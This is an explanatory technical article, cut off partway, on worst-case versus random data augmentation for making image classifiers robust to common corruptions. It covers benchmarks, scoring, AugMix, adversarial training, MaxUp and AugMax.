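# Worst-case data augmentation for robustness to common image corruptions

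## What are common corruptions, and how does worst-case augmentation differ from random augmentation?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". Engineers train it on labelled photographs and then test it on new ones. Classifiers do well on clean pictures that resemble the training set, but much worse when the same pictures are grainy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed, often when a person could still label them easily. Researchers call these changes common corruptions, meaning alterations that nobody chose in order to fool a model.

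One remedy is data augmentation, which means altering the training images so that the network learns from more variety. Random augmentation chooses the alterations by chance. Worst-case augmentation searches for the alterations that give the current network the highest loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) and trains the network on them. The search takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than random augmentation, which takes little computation and already works well.

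### The test sets

Most work on the problem uses two test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C is made from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. CIFAR-10-C is made from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. In both cases, a program applies 15 types of corruption at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of the original test set. The types fall into four groups. The percentages below are AlexNet's average error on each type. AlexNet is a network from 2012 that is used as the baseline for ImageNet-C.

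| Group | Corruption types and AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6%), shot (89.4%), impulse (92.3%) |
| Blur | defocus (82.0%), frosted glass (82.6%), motion (78.6%), zoom (79.8%) |
| Weather | snow (86.7%), frost (82.7%), fog (81.9%), brightness (56.5%) |
| Digital | contrast (85.3%), elastic stretching (64.6%), pixelation (71.8%), JPEG compression (60.7%) |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects that occur in real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Where possible, the program that generates the corruptions varies them from image to image, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern.

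Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. Earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur does not cope with other kinds, so a good score after such training would show only that the network had learned those particular corruptions. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, nevertheless train with Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15, so their scores on the noise group do not measure performance on new corruptions.

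Even a spare corruption, one outside the 15 test types, can closely resemble a test corruption. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, report results for a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) trained with speckle noise. Its normalised errors on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise fell from 80, 82 and 83 to 51, 47 and 55, while its error on zoom blur stayed at 80. The average over all 15 types improved by 8.4 points, and about 6 of those points came from the three noise types. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes the problem more generally. Two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other, and an estimate of robustness depends a good deal on which corruptions the benchmark contains.

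There is some evidence that simulated corruptions can substitute for real ones, at least for blur. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that models ranked in much the same order on them as on the synthetic blurs.

### Two ways of scoring

Corruption accuracy is the unweighted average of a network's accuracy over all corruption types and severities. Some papers call it robustness accuracy or robust accuracy (RA), but other papers use "robust accuracy" for accuracy under deliberate attack.

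Mean corruption error (mCE) counts errors, so lower is better. On ImageNet-C the error on each type is first divided by AlexNet's, to allow for some corruptions being harder than others. With $E_{s,c}$ for the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

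An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average error of about 70.9% on Gaussian noise. Dividing this by AlexNet's 88.6% gives a corruption error of 80 (papers write the ratio as a percentage). On brightness, the ResNet-50 averages about 32.2% and AlexNet 56.5%, which gives 57. If the benchmark had only these two corruptions, the mCE would be 68.5, although the ResNet-50 would mislabel only 51.6% of the images. Over all 15 types, its mCE is 76.7, which corresponds to a plain error of roughly 61%.

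Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much an improvement counts. Reducing a model's error on Gaussian noise by ten percentage points lowers its corruption error for that noise by about 11 points. The same reduction on brightness lowers the corruption error by nearly 18 points, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness. A score above 100 means the model does worse than AlexNet.

CIFAR-10-C has no agreed reference network, so "mCE" there usually means the plain average error, or 100 minus corruption accuracy. An mCE of 12 on CIFAR-10-C and one of 70 on ImageNet-C are therefore in different units. ImageNet-C figures are also not safe to compare across papers. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report 76.7 for their ResNet-50 and 80.6 for one they trained with a different codebase, both without special augmentation.

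### Random augmentation: AugMix

Most worst-case methods build on or compete with a random method called AugMix. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) built *AugMix* from simple image operations such as rotating, shearing, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). They left out contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes, and all noise and blur, to avoid overlapping with the test corruptions.

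1. Build three chains. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly drawn operations in sequence to the original image, with a random strength wherever the operation has one.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to one, and average the three results pixel by pixel with those weights. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which at the default setting makes every split equally likely.
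3. Draw one more number $m$ between 0 and 1 (from a Beta distribution, by default uniform) and blend: $m$ parts of the original image to $1-m$ parts of the mixture.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second, different version.

For example, if the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m = 0.6$, the final image is 60% original, and the three chains contribute 20%, 12% and 8%.

Long chains of operations add variety but soon make images unrecognizable. Averaging several short chains, and then mixing the original back in, keeps the variety and limits the damage. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness (2025)* offers some support for this approach. It found that augmentations that produced at least some images near the originals improved overall robustness, while a style-changing augmentation that produced none did not. But closeness to the originals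 can't fully explain robustness, because in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, adding images repainted in the style of artworks lowered ImageNet-C mCE from 76.7 to 69.3.

AugMix's other half is a consistency loss. The network gives each image a list of class probabilities, and there are now three lists: $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$, $p_2$ for the two altered versions. Training minimises

$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big)$$

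where $y$ is the correct label, $M$ is the average of the three lists, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one list is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three predictions agree. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Then $M$ is 0.8 and the penalty is about 0.06 before multiplication by $\lambda$. The label enters only through the original image; the altered versions matter only through the demand that predictions agree.

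On CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured 26.9% error for a Wide ResNet with standard training. Applying one random chain of augmentations per image reduced the error to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method, AugMix, gave 11.2%. The loss therefore lowers error by about two points in both cases, so a worst-case method that uses it should be compared with a random method that also uses it. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4.

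### Random augmentation: DeepAugment

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced, distorts training images by passing them through damaged neural networks. It uses two image-to-image networks, one built to compress pictures (CAE) and one to sharpen them (EDSR), which normally return something close to their input. As a picture passes through, DeepAugment randomly alters the network, for example by negating, zeroing or transposing some of the weights, or by distorting the signals between layers. The picture comes out recognisable but with odd colours, smears or textures. The distorted copies can be made once and stored, and the classifier then trains on them together with the clean images. DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6. The choice of networks seems not to matter much. On a separate test of paintings,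 toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, distorting the training images with an untrained, randomly weighted network worked about as well as using the two trained ones (57.6% error against 57.8%).

### Adversarial training

The idea of training on the worst case comes from a different problem, that of deliberate attack. An attacker who knows a network can change each pixel by an amount too small to notice and still make the network give a wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as two nested problems:

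$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $S$ is the set of allowed pixel changes $\delta$. The inner maximisation searches $S$ for the change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.

For the inner problem they use projected gradient ascent (usually abbreviated PGD, for projected gradient descent). The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The procedure moves every pixel a fixed step in the harmful direction, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the allowed range, and repeats:

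$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. Their CIFAR-10 setting allows changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and takes 7 steps of size 2 from a random start. A pixel with value 100 may thus end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

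A few such steps are not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on individual images and found many different local maxima with very similar losses, which suggests that one run is about as good as another. This evidence is for small pixel changes and may not carry over to rotation angles or the weights of a damaged network.

Ordinary adversarial training has a mixed record against common corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues found that it gave a CIFAR-10-C error of 27.2% averaged over four architectures, compared with 29.0% for standard training and 12.5% for AugMix, and that it raised error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues measured an mCE of 94.0 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and 76.7 without it. But Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions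 Through Adversarial Augmentations*, reduced CIFAR-10-C error from 29.4% to 17.4% with a version that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The set of changes being searched evidently matters a lot. Worst-case augmentation searches a different set, made up of visible alterations such as colour shifts and distortions instead of faint pixel patterns.

### The two objectives

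Write $a_\phi(x)$ for the image $x$ after an augmentation with parameters $\phi$, which might include an angle, a strength or a mixing weight. Random augmentation draws $\phi$ from a fixed distribution $p$ and minimises the expected loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(a_\phi(x)), y)\big]$$

Worst-case augmentation replaces the inner average with a maximum over a permitted set $\Phi$:

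$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\big[L(f_\theta(a_\phi(x)), y)\big]$$

Suppose an image has four possible alterations, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 under the current network. Random augmentation samples from a distribution $p$ that stays fixed during training. If $p$ is uniform, the expected loss is 0.65 and the network trains on the highest-loss alteration a quarter of the time. The worst-case method always trains on the highest-loss alteration, which can change as the network improves.

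The set $\Phi$ needs limits, because the easiest way to make a picture hard to classify is to destroy it. Calian and colleagues point out that an unrestricted search over an image-to-image network's weights could cancel them and return a blank image. Random augmentation carries a milder form of this risk. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues show a colour operation that turns a picture of one kind of bird into what looks like another. A random method would occasionally produce such pictures, but a search for high loss tends to find them, since a picture whose label has become wrong has a very high loss.

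In practice, methods can fall between the two objectives. A simple adversary (the usual name for the search procedure) draws several random alterations and keeps the one with the highest loss. With one draw this is random augmentation, and with more draws it gets closer to the maximum. Many methods also search over some parameters and sample the rest at random, so their objective is an average of maximum losses. Each extra draw or gradient step adds computation to training.

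### What the adversary controls

The worst-case methods differ mainly in which parameters they hand to the search.

- **Mixing weights.** AugMax, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, draws operations, strengths and chain lengths at random as AugMix does, then searches for the worst chain weights and the worst blend with the original.
- **Operation strengths.** The search can instead set rotation angles or the number of pixels by which to shift the image, with the mixing left random. Wang and colleagues built such a method for comparison.
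- **Network weights.** AdversarialAugment, the method of Calian and colleagues, alters the weights of an image-to-image network, as DeepAugment does, but by gradient ascent instead of by chance. Adversarial mixing, an earlier method, searches over the inputs of an image-generating network.
- **A noise distribution.** In the adversarial noise training of Rusak and colleagues, the search shapes the distribution from which the noise comes, and the individual noise values remain random.
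- **Frequencies.** Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and some methods search for the most harmful change to those waves.

Wang and colleagues use the name "AdvMix" for the comparison method that chooses operation strengths adversarially, while Calian and colleagues use it for adversarial mixing with a generative network.

Some papers use the word "adversarial" where no search against the model takes place. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) adds a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel, and calls the results adversarial because they look unnatural and lie far from ordinary training images. The paper states that it skips the optimisation. Its method is a random augmentation under the definitions above, since it chooses each wave without using the network's loss. The term "natural adversarial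 examples" refers to ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs selected because existing classifiers got them wrong. That selection depended on a model, but it happened once, when the set was assembled, and plays no part in training.

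## Why would training on the hardest augmentation help with average corruptions?

Training on the worst alteration of each image optimises something CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C do not measure, since both score average accuracy. But minimising the average training loss does not directly optimise those scores either. Random augmentation minimises the mean loss over the operations its designers chose, while the benchmarks average over corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. A network can have a low mean loss in training and still fail badly on a few alterations, and those few may be the ones that resemble the test corruptions.

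### Keeping the worst of several draws

*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest adversary, which draws $m$ random augmentations of an image and keeps only the one with the highest loss for training. This method works with any existing random augmentation and needs no gradient with respect to the augmentation's parameters.

Suppose an augmentation is hard for the current network (loss 2.0) with probability 0.2 and easy (loss 0.1) otherwise. The mean loss is $0.2 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.48$. With four draws, at least one is hard with probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$, so the expected worst loss is about 1.22. Training on the worst draw therefore uses a hard augmentation 59% of the time instead of 20%.

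Selecting from $m$ draws reweights the alterations only mildly. An alteration must be drawn before it can be selected, so selection can make it at most $m$ times as frequent. One that comes up once in 10,000 draws is still very rare at $m = 4$. A gradient search doesn't have this limit, so it can find rare failures that sampling would miss, but it can also find rare alterations that ruin the image.

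### What the maximum adds to the average

Gong and colleagues also show what the maximum does mathematically when the augmentation is a small amount of Gaussian noise. Near an image $x$ the loss is roughly a straight slope, so a noise pattern $\delta$ changes it by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. Averaged over many patterns, these changes cancel. The largest of $m$ changes does not cancel, and its expected size is proportional to the steepness of the slope:

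$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le m} L(x+\delta_i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] + c_m\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2 + O(\sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $c_m$ is zero for a single draw and grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$. MaxUp therefore penalises networks whose loss changes quickly when the pixels change, without computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Take two networks that both have a loss of 0.30 on an image, with gradient norms of 1 and 5, and let $\sigma$ be 0.05. Under random augmentation, their expected losses are the same to first order. Under worst-of-four, the losses are about 0.35 and 0.56, so training favours the smoother network. Extra draws have diminishing returns, since $c_m$ is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.87 for twenty.

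This result is about small changes, and the straight-slope approximation is poor for changes like posterising or a 30-degree rotation. For other small random perturbations, the theorem gives upper and lower bounds instead of an exact coefficient. Some evidence also suggests that this kind of smoothness is not the main reason for the gains in robustness. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) penalised the gradient directly and found only a limited benefit on CIFAR-10-C, too small to explain the gains they got from adversarial training or Gaussian noise.

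MaxUp was tested mostly on clean images. Compared with CutMix, a random augmentation that pastes patches of one training image into another, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 79.83% to 80.26% for a ResNet-101. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. Compared with Cutout, which blanks out a random patch, accuracy rose from 73.64% to 75.26% for a ResNet-110 and from 81.59% to 82.48% for a Wide ResNet. Gong and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a correct prediction is guaranteed under any pixel change up to a given total size. For most sizes, worst-of-$m$ Gaussian noise did slightly better than an earlier method that searched by gradient. These results show that selecting hard augmentations can improve generalisation, but Gong and colleagues report no scores on CIFAR-10-C or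 ImageNet-C, so it remains open whether MaxUp improves accuracy on corrupted images.

### Rotations and shifts, where the test is an average

Work on rotations and shifts tests the question more closely. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) had already trained networks on the worst of ten random draws, from rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. They compared these with networks trained on ordinary random augmentation over the same range, and tested both on random and worst-case rotations and shifts. The average-case test used exactly the distribution that the randomly augmented networks had trained on, which ought to favour them.

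Random augmentation still did worse than worst-of-ten on randomly transformed images, with 90.92% accuracy against 92.35% on CIFAR-10 and 68.60% against 73.19% on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap probably overstates the benefit of worst-of-ten, because random augmentation also cut accuracy on clean images from 75.96% to 65.96%, a suspiciously large drop for such a common technique, while worst-of-ten left it at 76.14%. The CIFAR-10 gap is smaller and easier to believe. However, worst-of-ten took about six times as long to train, and part of its advantage could come from training on more hard cases. In the worked example above, random augmentation would need about three times as many training steps to include as many hard cases.

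In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) proved that a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the average loss on natural images. Their theorem assumes that all transformed versions of an image have the same label (or the same label probabilities, if the image is ambiguous), that the network can represent any classifier that ignores the transformations, and that data are unlimited. The intuition is that such a classifier gives the same prediction for every version of an image, so its worst and average losses across those versions are equal.

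Their experiments also provide the best evidence that the gains don't come from the search alone. They measured grid accuracy, the share of test images that a network gets right under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a grid. On CIFAR-10, plain random augmentation scored 58.29% and plain worst-of-ten 71.17%. Random augmentation with a consistency penalty (here a KL divergence between the predictions for the original and the altered image) scored 73.50%, beating plain worst-of-ten even though grid accuracy measures worst-case performance. Worst-of-ten with the penalty scored highest, at 77.34%, so the search and the penalty both help. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight using test-set scores, which favours the penalised methods somewhat, but the gaps are large.

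A stronger search also doesn't always train a more robust network. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient ascent, which works well on pixels, often gets stuck on rotations and shifts because the loss has many poor local maxima. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy against 200 gradient steps, but only 20.1% against the worst of ten random draws. Yet when Yang and colleagues trained networks with the same penalty, five gradient steps gave 77.80% grid accuracy, compared with 75.9% for worst-of-ten. Training seems to need alterations that are harder than average, but not necessarily the hardest available.

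### When the test corruptions are unknown

Rotations are a convenient case because the same transformations appear in training and testing. Common corruptions are supposed to be new to the network. Calian and colleagues give conditions under which augmentation should work anyway. Call the unknown distribution of test corruptions $\alpha$ and the training distribution $\beta$. They assume two things:

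1. **Coverage.** Any set of corruptions that has a positive probability under $\alpha$ also has a positive probability under $\beta$, however small.
2. **Label preservation.** No corruption drawn from $\beta$ changes the correct label.

They also assume that some setting of the network's weights classifies everything correctly. An idealised random learner, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, then reduces its average error under $\beta$ to zero. This average can only be zero if the error is zero almost everywhere, so the error under $\alpha$ is zero too. An idealised worst-case learner reduces the largest error to zero, so its error under $\alpha$ is also zero. Both learners are consistent, meaning that they converge to the right answer as the data grow.

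This justifies random augmentation as much as it justifies the adversary. Any advantage of the adversary has to arise before convergence, while the network still makes mistakes and their distribution matters. Suppose fog makes up 1% of the training alterations and half of the test corruptions, and a network misclassifies 30% of foggy images and nothing else. Its average training error is only 0.3%, but its test error is 15%. Its worst-case training error is 30%, because fog causes a mistake on 30% of the images. Worst-case training therefore pushes the network strongly to correct its mistakes on fog, while random augmentation hardly does.

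Calian and colleagues make the same point more formally in an appendix, using a PAC-Bayesian bound (an upper limit on the true error, made up of the training error plus a term that shrinks as the data grow). The training error in the bound is an average over $\alpha$, which nobody can sample from. DeepAugment replaces it with an average over $\beta$, which is a worse substitute the more the two distributions differ in the weight they give each corruption. In the fog example, the weights differ by a factor of 50. Calian and colleagues' method, AdversarialAugment, minimises the worst-case error over $\beta$, which is at least as large as the average over $\alpha$ under the coverage assumption.

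This difference is real but limited, because lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. For example, one network might have a worst-case error of 30% and a test error of 15%, while another has 25% and 20%. The second network is better under the worst-case objective, even though it does worse on the benchmark.

The assumptions are also too strict for real images, as Calian and colleagues acknowledge. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a sufficiently extreme draw will always destroy the picture. In a further appendix they relax the conditions. Let $\gamma$ be the probability of drawing an image too close to the boundary between classes, and let $\Phi_1$ be the set of corruptions that the training distribution covers and that leave the labels of all other images intact. With unlimited data, the learner's error rate is then at most

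$$\gamma + 1 - \alpha(\Phi_1)$$

If 2% of images are too close to a boundary and 10% of the test corruptions fall outside $\Phi_1$, the error is at most 12%. This bound was derived for the worst-case learner, but the argument uses only the fact that the learner makes no mistakes on the covered part, and an idealised random learner makes none there either. The relaxed version therefore explains why imperfect coverage is tolerable, but gives no further reason to search for the hardest augmentation.

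To check whether image-to-image networks could reproduce the common corruptions, they took 640 CIFAR-10 images and adjusted a network's weights to bring its output for each clean image as close as possible to the corrupted copy. On SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, the sharpening network EDSR averaged 0.91 and the compression network CAE 0.84. Both did poorly on brightness and snow. The results are encouraging, but the test was lenient because it discouraged large weight changes without imposing the hard limit used in training. Some of these corruptions may therefore lie outside the set the adversary can search.

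### Overfitting to one noise strength

Kireev and colleagues found a clear case where averaging goes wrong. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by adding Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05 (on a 0–1 pixel scale) to every image. When they measured the loss at different noise strengths, it was lowest near 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the networks did worse even on images with less noise than they had trained on.

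This happens because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in so many dimensions random noise patterns all have nearly the same total size, here about $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} = 2.77$. Almost none fall below 2.6 or above 2.9. Training on this noise covers a thin shell around each image and leaves out the space inside it. $\ell_2$ adversarial training, which limits the total size of the change, searches the whole ball inside that limit, and Kireev and colleagues saw no such overfitting with it.

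They also found a much simpler remedy, which is to add noise to only half of the images. The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted images. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
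| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The worst-case method beats Gaussian noise applied to every image on both corruption benchmarks, but loses on both to noise applied to half the images. Kireev and colleagues treat the noise results as illustrative only, because Gaussian noise is in the test set. Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy on the weather and digital groups of CIFAR-10-C, whereas $\ell_2$ adversarial training improved the average of all four groups. But AugMix, which trains on no noise, reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C in the same experiments. The overfitting is thus an argument against narrow random augmentation. A worst-case method still has to outperform AugMix, which already varies its operations, strengths and mixing weights.

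It is still surprising that $\ell_2$ adversarial training helps as much as it does, because its changes are tiny. The best limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, and typical corruptions are at least ten times larger. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer an explanation for noise. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near an image, the distance $d$ to the nearest error and the error rate $\mu$ under Gaussian noise determine each other:

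$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. Doubling that distance would cut the error rate to about two in a million. Real networks came fairly close to this relationship in their measurements. Pushing away the nearest error, which is what adversarial training does, should therefore also reduce average errors in noise.

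The relationship works in both directions, though, since training on random noise also increased the distance to the nearest errors. When Ford and colleagues varied the noise strength from image to image, Gaussian augmentation beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C overall, even with the Gaussian noise test left out. Adversarial training still did better on every type of blur. For adversarial training, they used the public network from Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. That limit now looks too high for robustness to common corruptions.

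The flat-boundary argument also doesn't apply to corruptions that don't behave like noise. On the most severe contrast corruption, that adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. The results for fog were similar. Training on the worst case from a poorly chosen set of changes can make a network worse at corruptions outside that set.

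### How hard is too hard

The hardest alteration may leave an image that no longer shows its label. If 1% of random alterations make an image unrecognisable, worst-of-four will train on such images up to about 4% of the time, and a thorough search would find one for nearly every image. To prevent this, Calian and colleagues limit how much the image-to-image network's weights can change, and blend an altered image back towards the original when the two differ too much. Even so, searching over CAE's weights blurred the small CIFAR-10 images so heavily that accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2% to 75.2%.

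**The network may lack the capacity to learn the hardest cases.** Kireev and colleagues varied how far adversarial training could change each pixel. CIFAR-10-C accuracy was 82.7% with a limit of 1 on the 0–255 scale, but 73.8% with the usual limit of 8, slightly below standard training. They attribute the drop to lost accuracy on clean images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones. This helps explain why earlier papers dismissed adversarial training for common corruptions, because those papers used networks trained for a different purpose, with the limit set too high. MaxUp reports a smaller effect of the same kind on CIFAR-100. Increasing the number of draws from 4 to 20 lowered the ResNet-110's accuracy from 75.26% to 74.37% but raised the much larger Wide ResNet's from 81.82% to 82.43%.

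**Training may become less varied.** In the worked example, with twenty draws the network would train on the hard case 99% of the time. If the hard cases are mostly of one kind, such as extreme rotations, selecting them makes a broad augmentation narrow, and the network could overfit to them much as it can to a single noise strength. This is an inference from the noise experiments, which did not involve selecting hard augmentations. AugMax avoids the most obvious form of the problem by choosing operations at random and searching only over how to mix them.

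**The hard cases may never occur.** Suppose one network has 10% error on every alteration except one, where it has 60%, and another has 20% error on all of them. A worst-case objective selects the second, but the first is clearly better if the exceptional alteration resembles nothing in the test set. The theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that this tradeoff would disappear with enough data and a large enough network. The MaxUp results on the smaller ResNet suggest that it remains for networks of ordinary size, so it matters a great deal which parameters the adversary controls and how far it can move them.

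## How does AugMax search for the worst mixture of random augmentations?

AugMax keeps AugMix's random chains of operations, and its adversary searches only over the weights of the three chains and the original image's share of the final image. Wang and colleagues designed it this way to combine the variety of random augmentation with the hard examples of adversarial training.

AugMix could produce any of these images by chance, because its random weights cover every possible mixture. AugMax therefore changes how often the network trains on each mixture, but adds no new kind of image. It adjusts only three values, the blend with the original and two chain weights (the third chain weight follows because the weights add up to one), whereas a pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 3,072. Because the result is a weighted average, each pixel stays between its darkest and brightest values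 in the four images being mixed.

### The objective

Let $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$ be the three altered versions of an image $x$, with chain weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and let $m$ be the original's share. The mixed image is

$$g(x; m, w) = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

The adversary looks for the mixture with the highest classification loss:

$$(m^*, w^*) = \arg\max_{m \in [0,1],\; w \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(g(x; m, w)), y\big)$$

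where $\Delta$ is the set of weights that are non-negative and add up to one. With $x^* = g(x; m^*, w^*)$ for the resulting image, training minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(f_\theta(x^*), y) + L(f_\theta(x), y)\big) + \lambda\, L_c(x, x^*)\Big]$$

Here $L_c$ is a consistency loss between the predictions on $x$ and $x^*$. The expectation is over the training images and the random operations.

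Unlike AugMix's loss, this loss uses the correct label with both the original and the altered image, at half weight each. This difference is unrelated to the search, so comparing AugMax with AugMix in its usual form changes the loss function as well as the images.

### The search

A plain gradient step on the weights could make one of them negative or change their sum. AugMax avoids this by giving each chain a score $p_i$, which can be any number, and converting the scores to weights with the softmax function, $w_i = e^{p_i} / \sum_j e^{p_j}$.

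1. Draw the operations and compute the three chain images. Pick random starting values for $m$ and the three scores, and blend.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ and the scores. Move each of them by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. If $m$ goes below 0 or above 1, put it back at the limit.
3. Convert the scores to weights and blend again.
4. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum of 5 or 10 steps.

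AugMax computes the image from each augmentation chain only once, and each search step changes how these images are blended. The gradient never has to pass through the augmentation operations, which helps because some of them have no useful gradient. For example, posterising rounds pixel values, so a tiny change in its strength usually leaves the image unchanged.

The gradients have a simple form. Write $h$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the mixed image, and $\bar{c}$ for the weighted average of the three chain images. Then

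$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = h \cdot (x - \bar{c}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = (1-m)\, w_i\; h \cdot (c_i(x) - \bar{c})$$

A chain's score rises if its image is more harmful than the current average of the chains, and falls if it is less harmful. AugMax uses only the sign of each gradient, so the score of a chain slightly more harmful than average rises as much per step as that of a far more harmful one.

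The number of steps is not entirely clear. The main text of the AugMax paper gives 5 for ImageNet and 10 for the other datasets, but its appendix gives 5 for all experiments. In Wang and colleagues' released code, the example commands for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 set 10 steps, while the file name of an example CIFAR-10 model seems to record 5. Ten steps can change the mixture much more than five.

### Stopping at the first mistake

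Because of the fourth step, AugMax usually doesn't train on the worst mixture it could reach. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.62 at the random start, 0.56 after one step and 0.49 after two. The search stops there, with a loss of 0.71. If it had run for ten steps, it might have reached a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 2.30.

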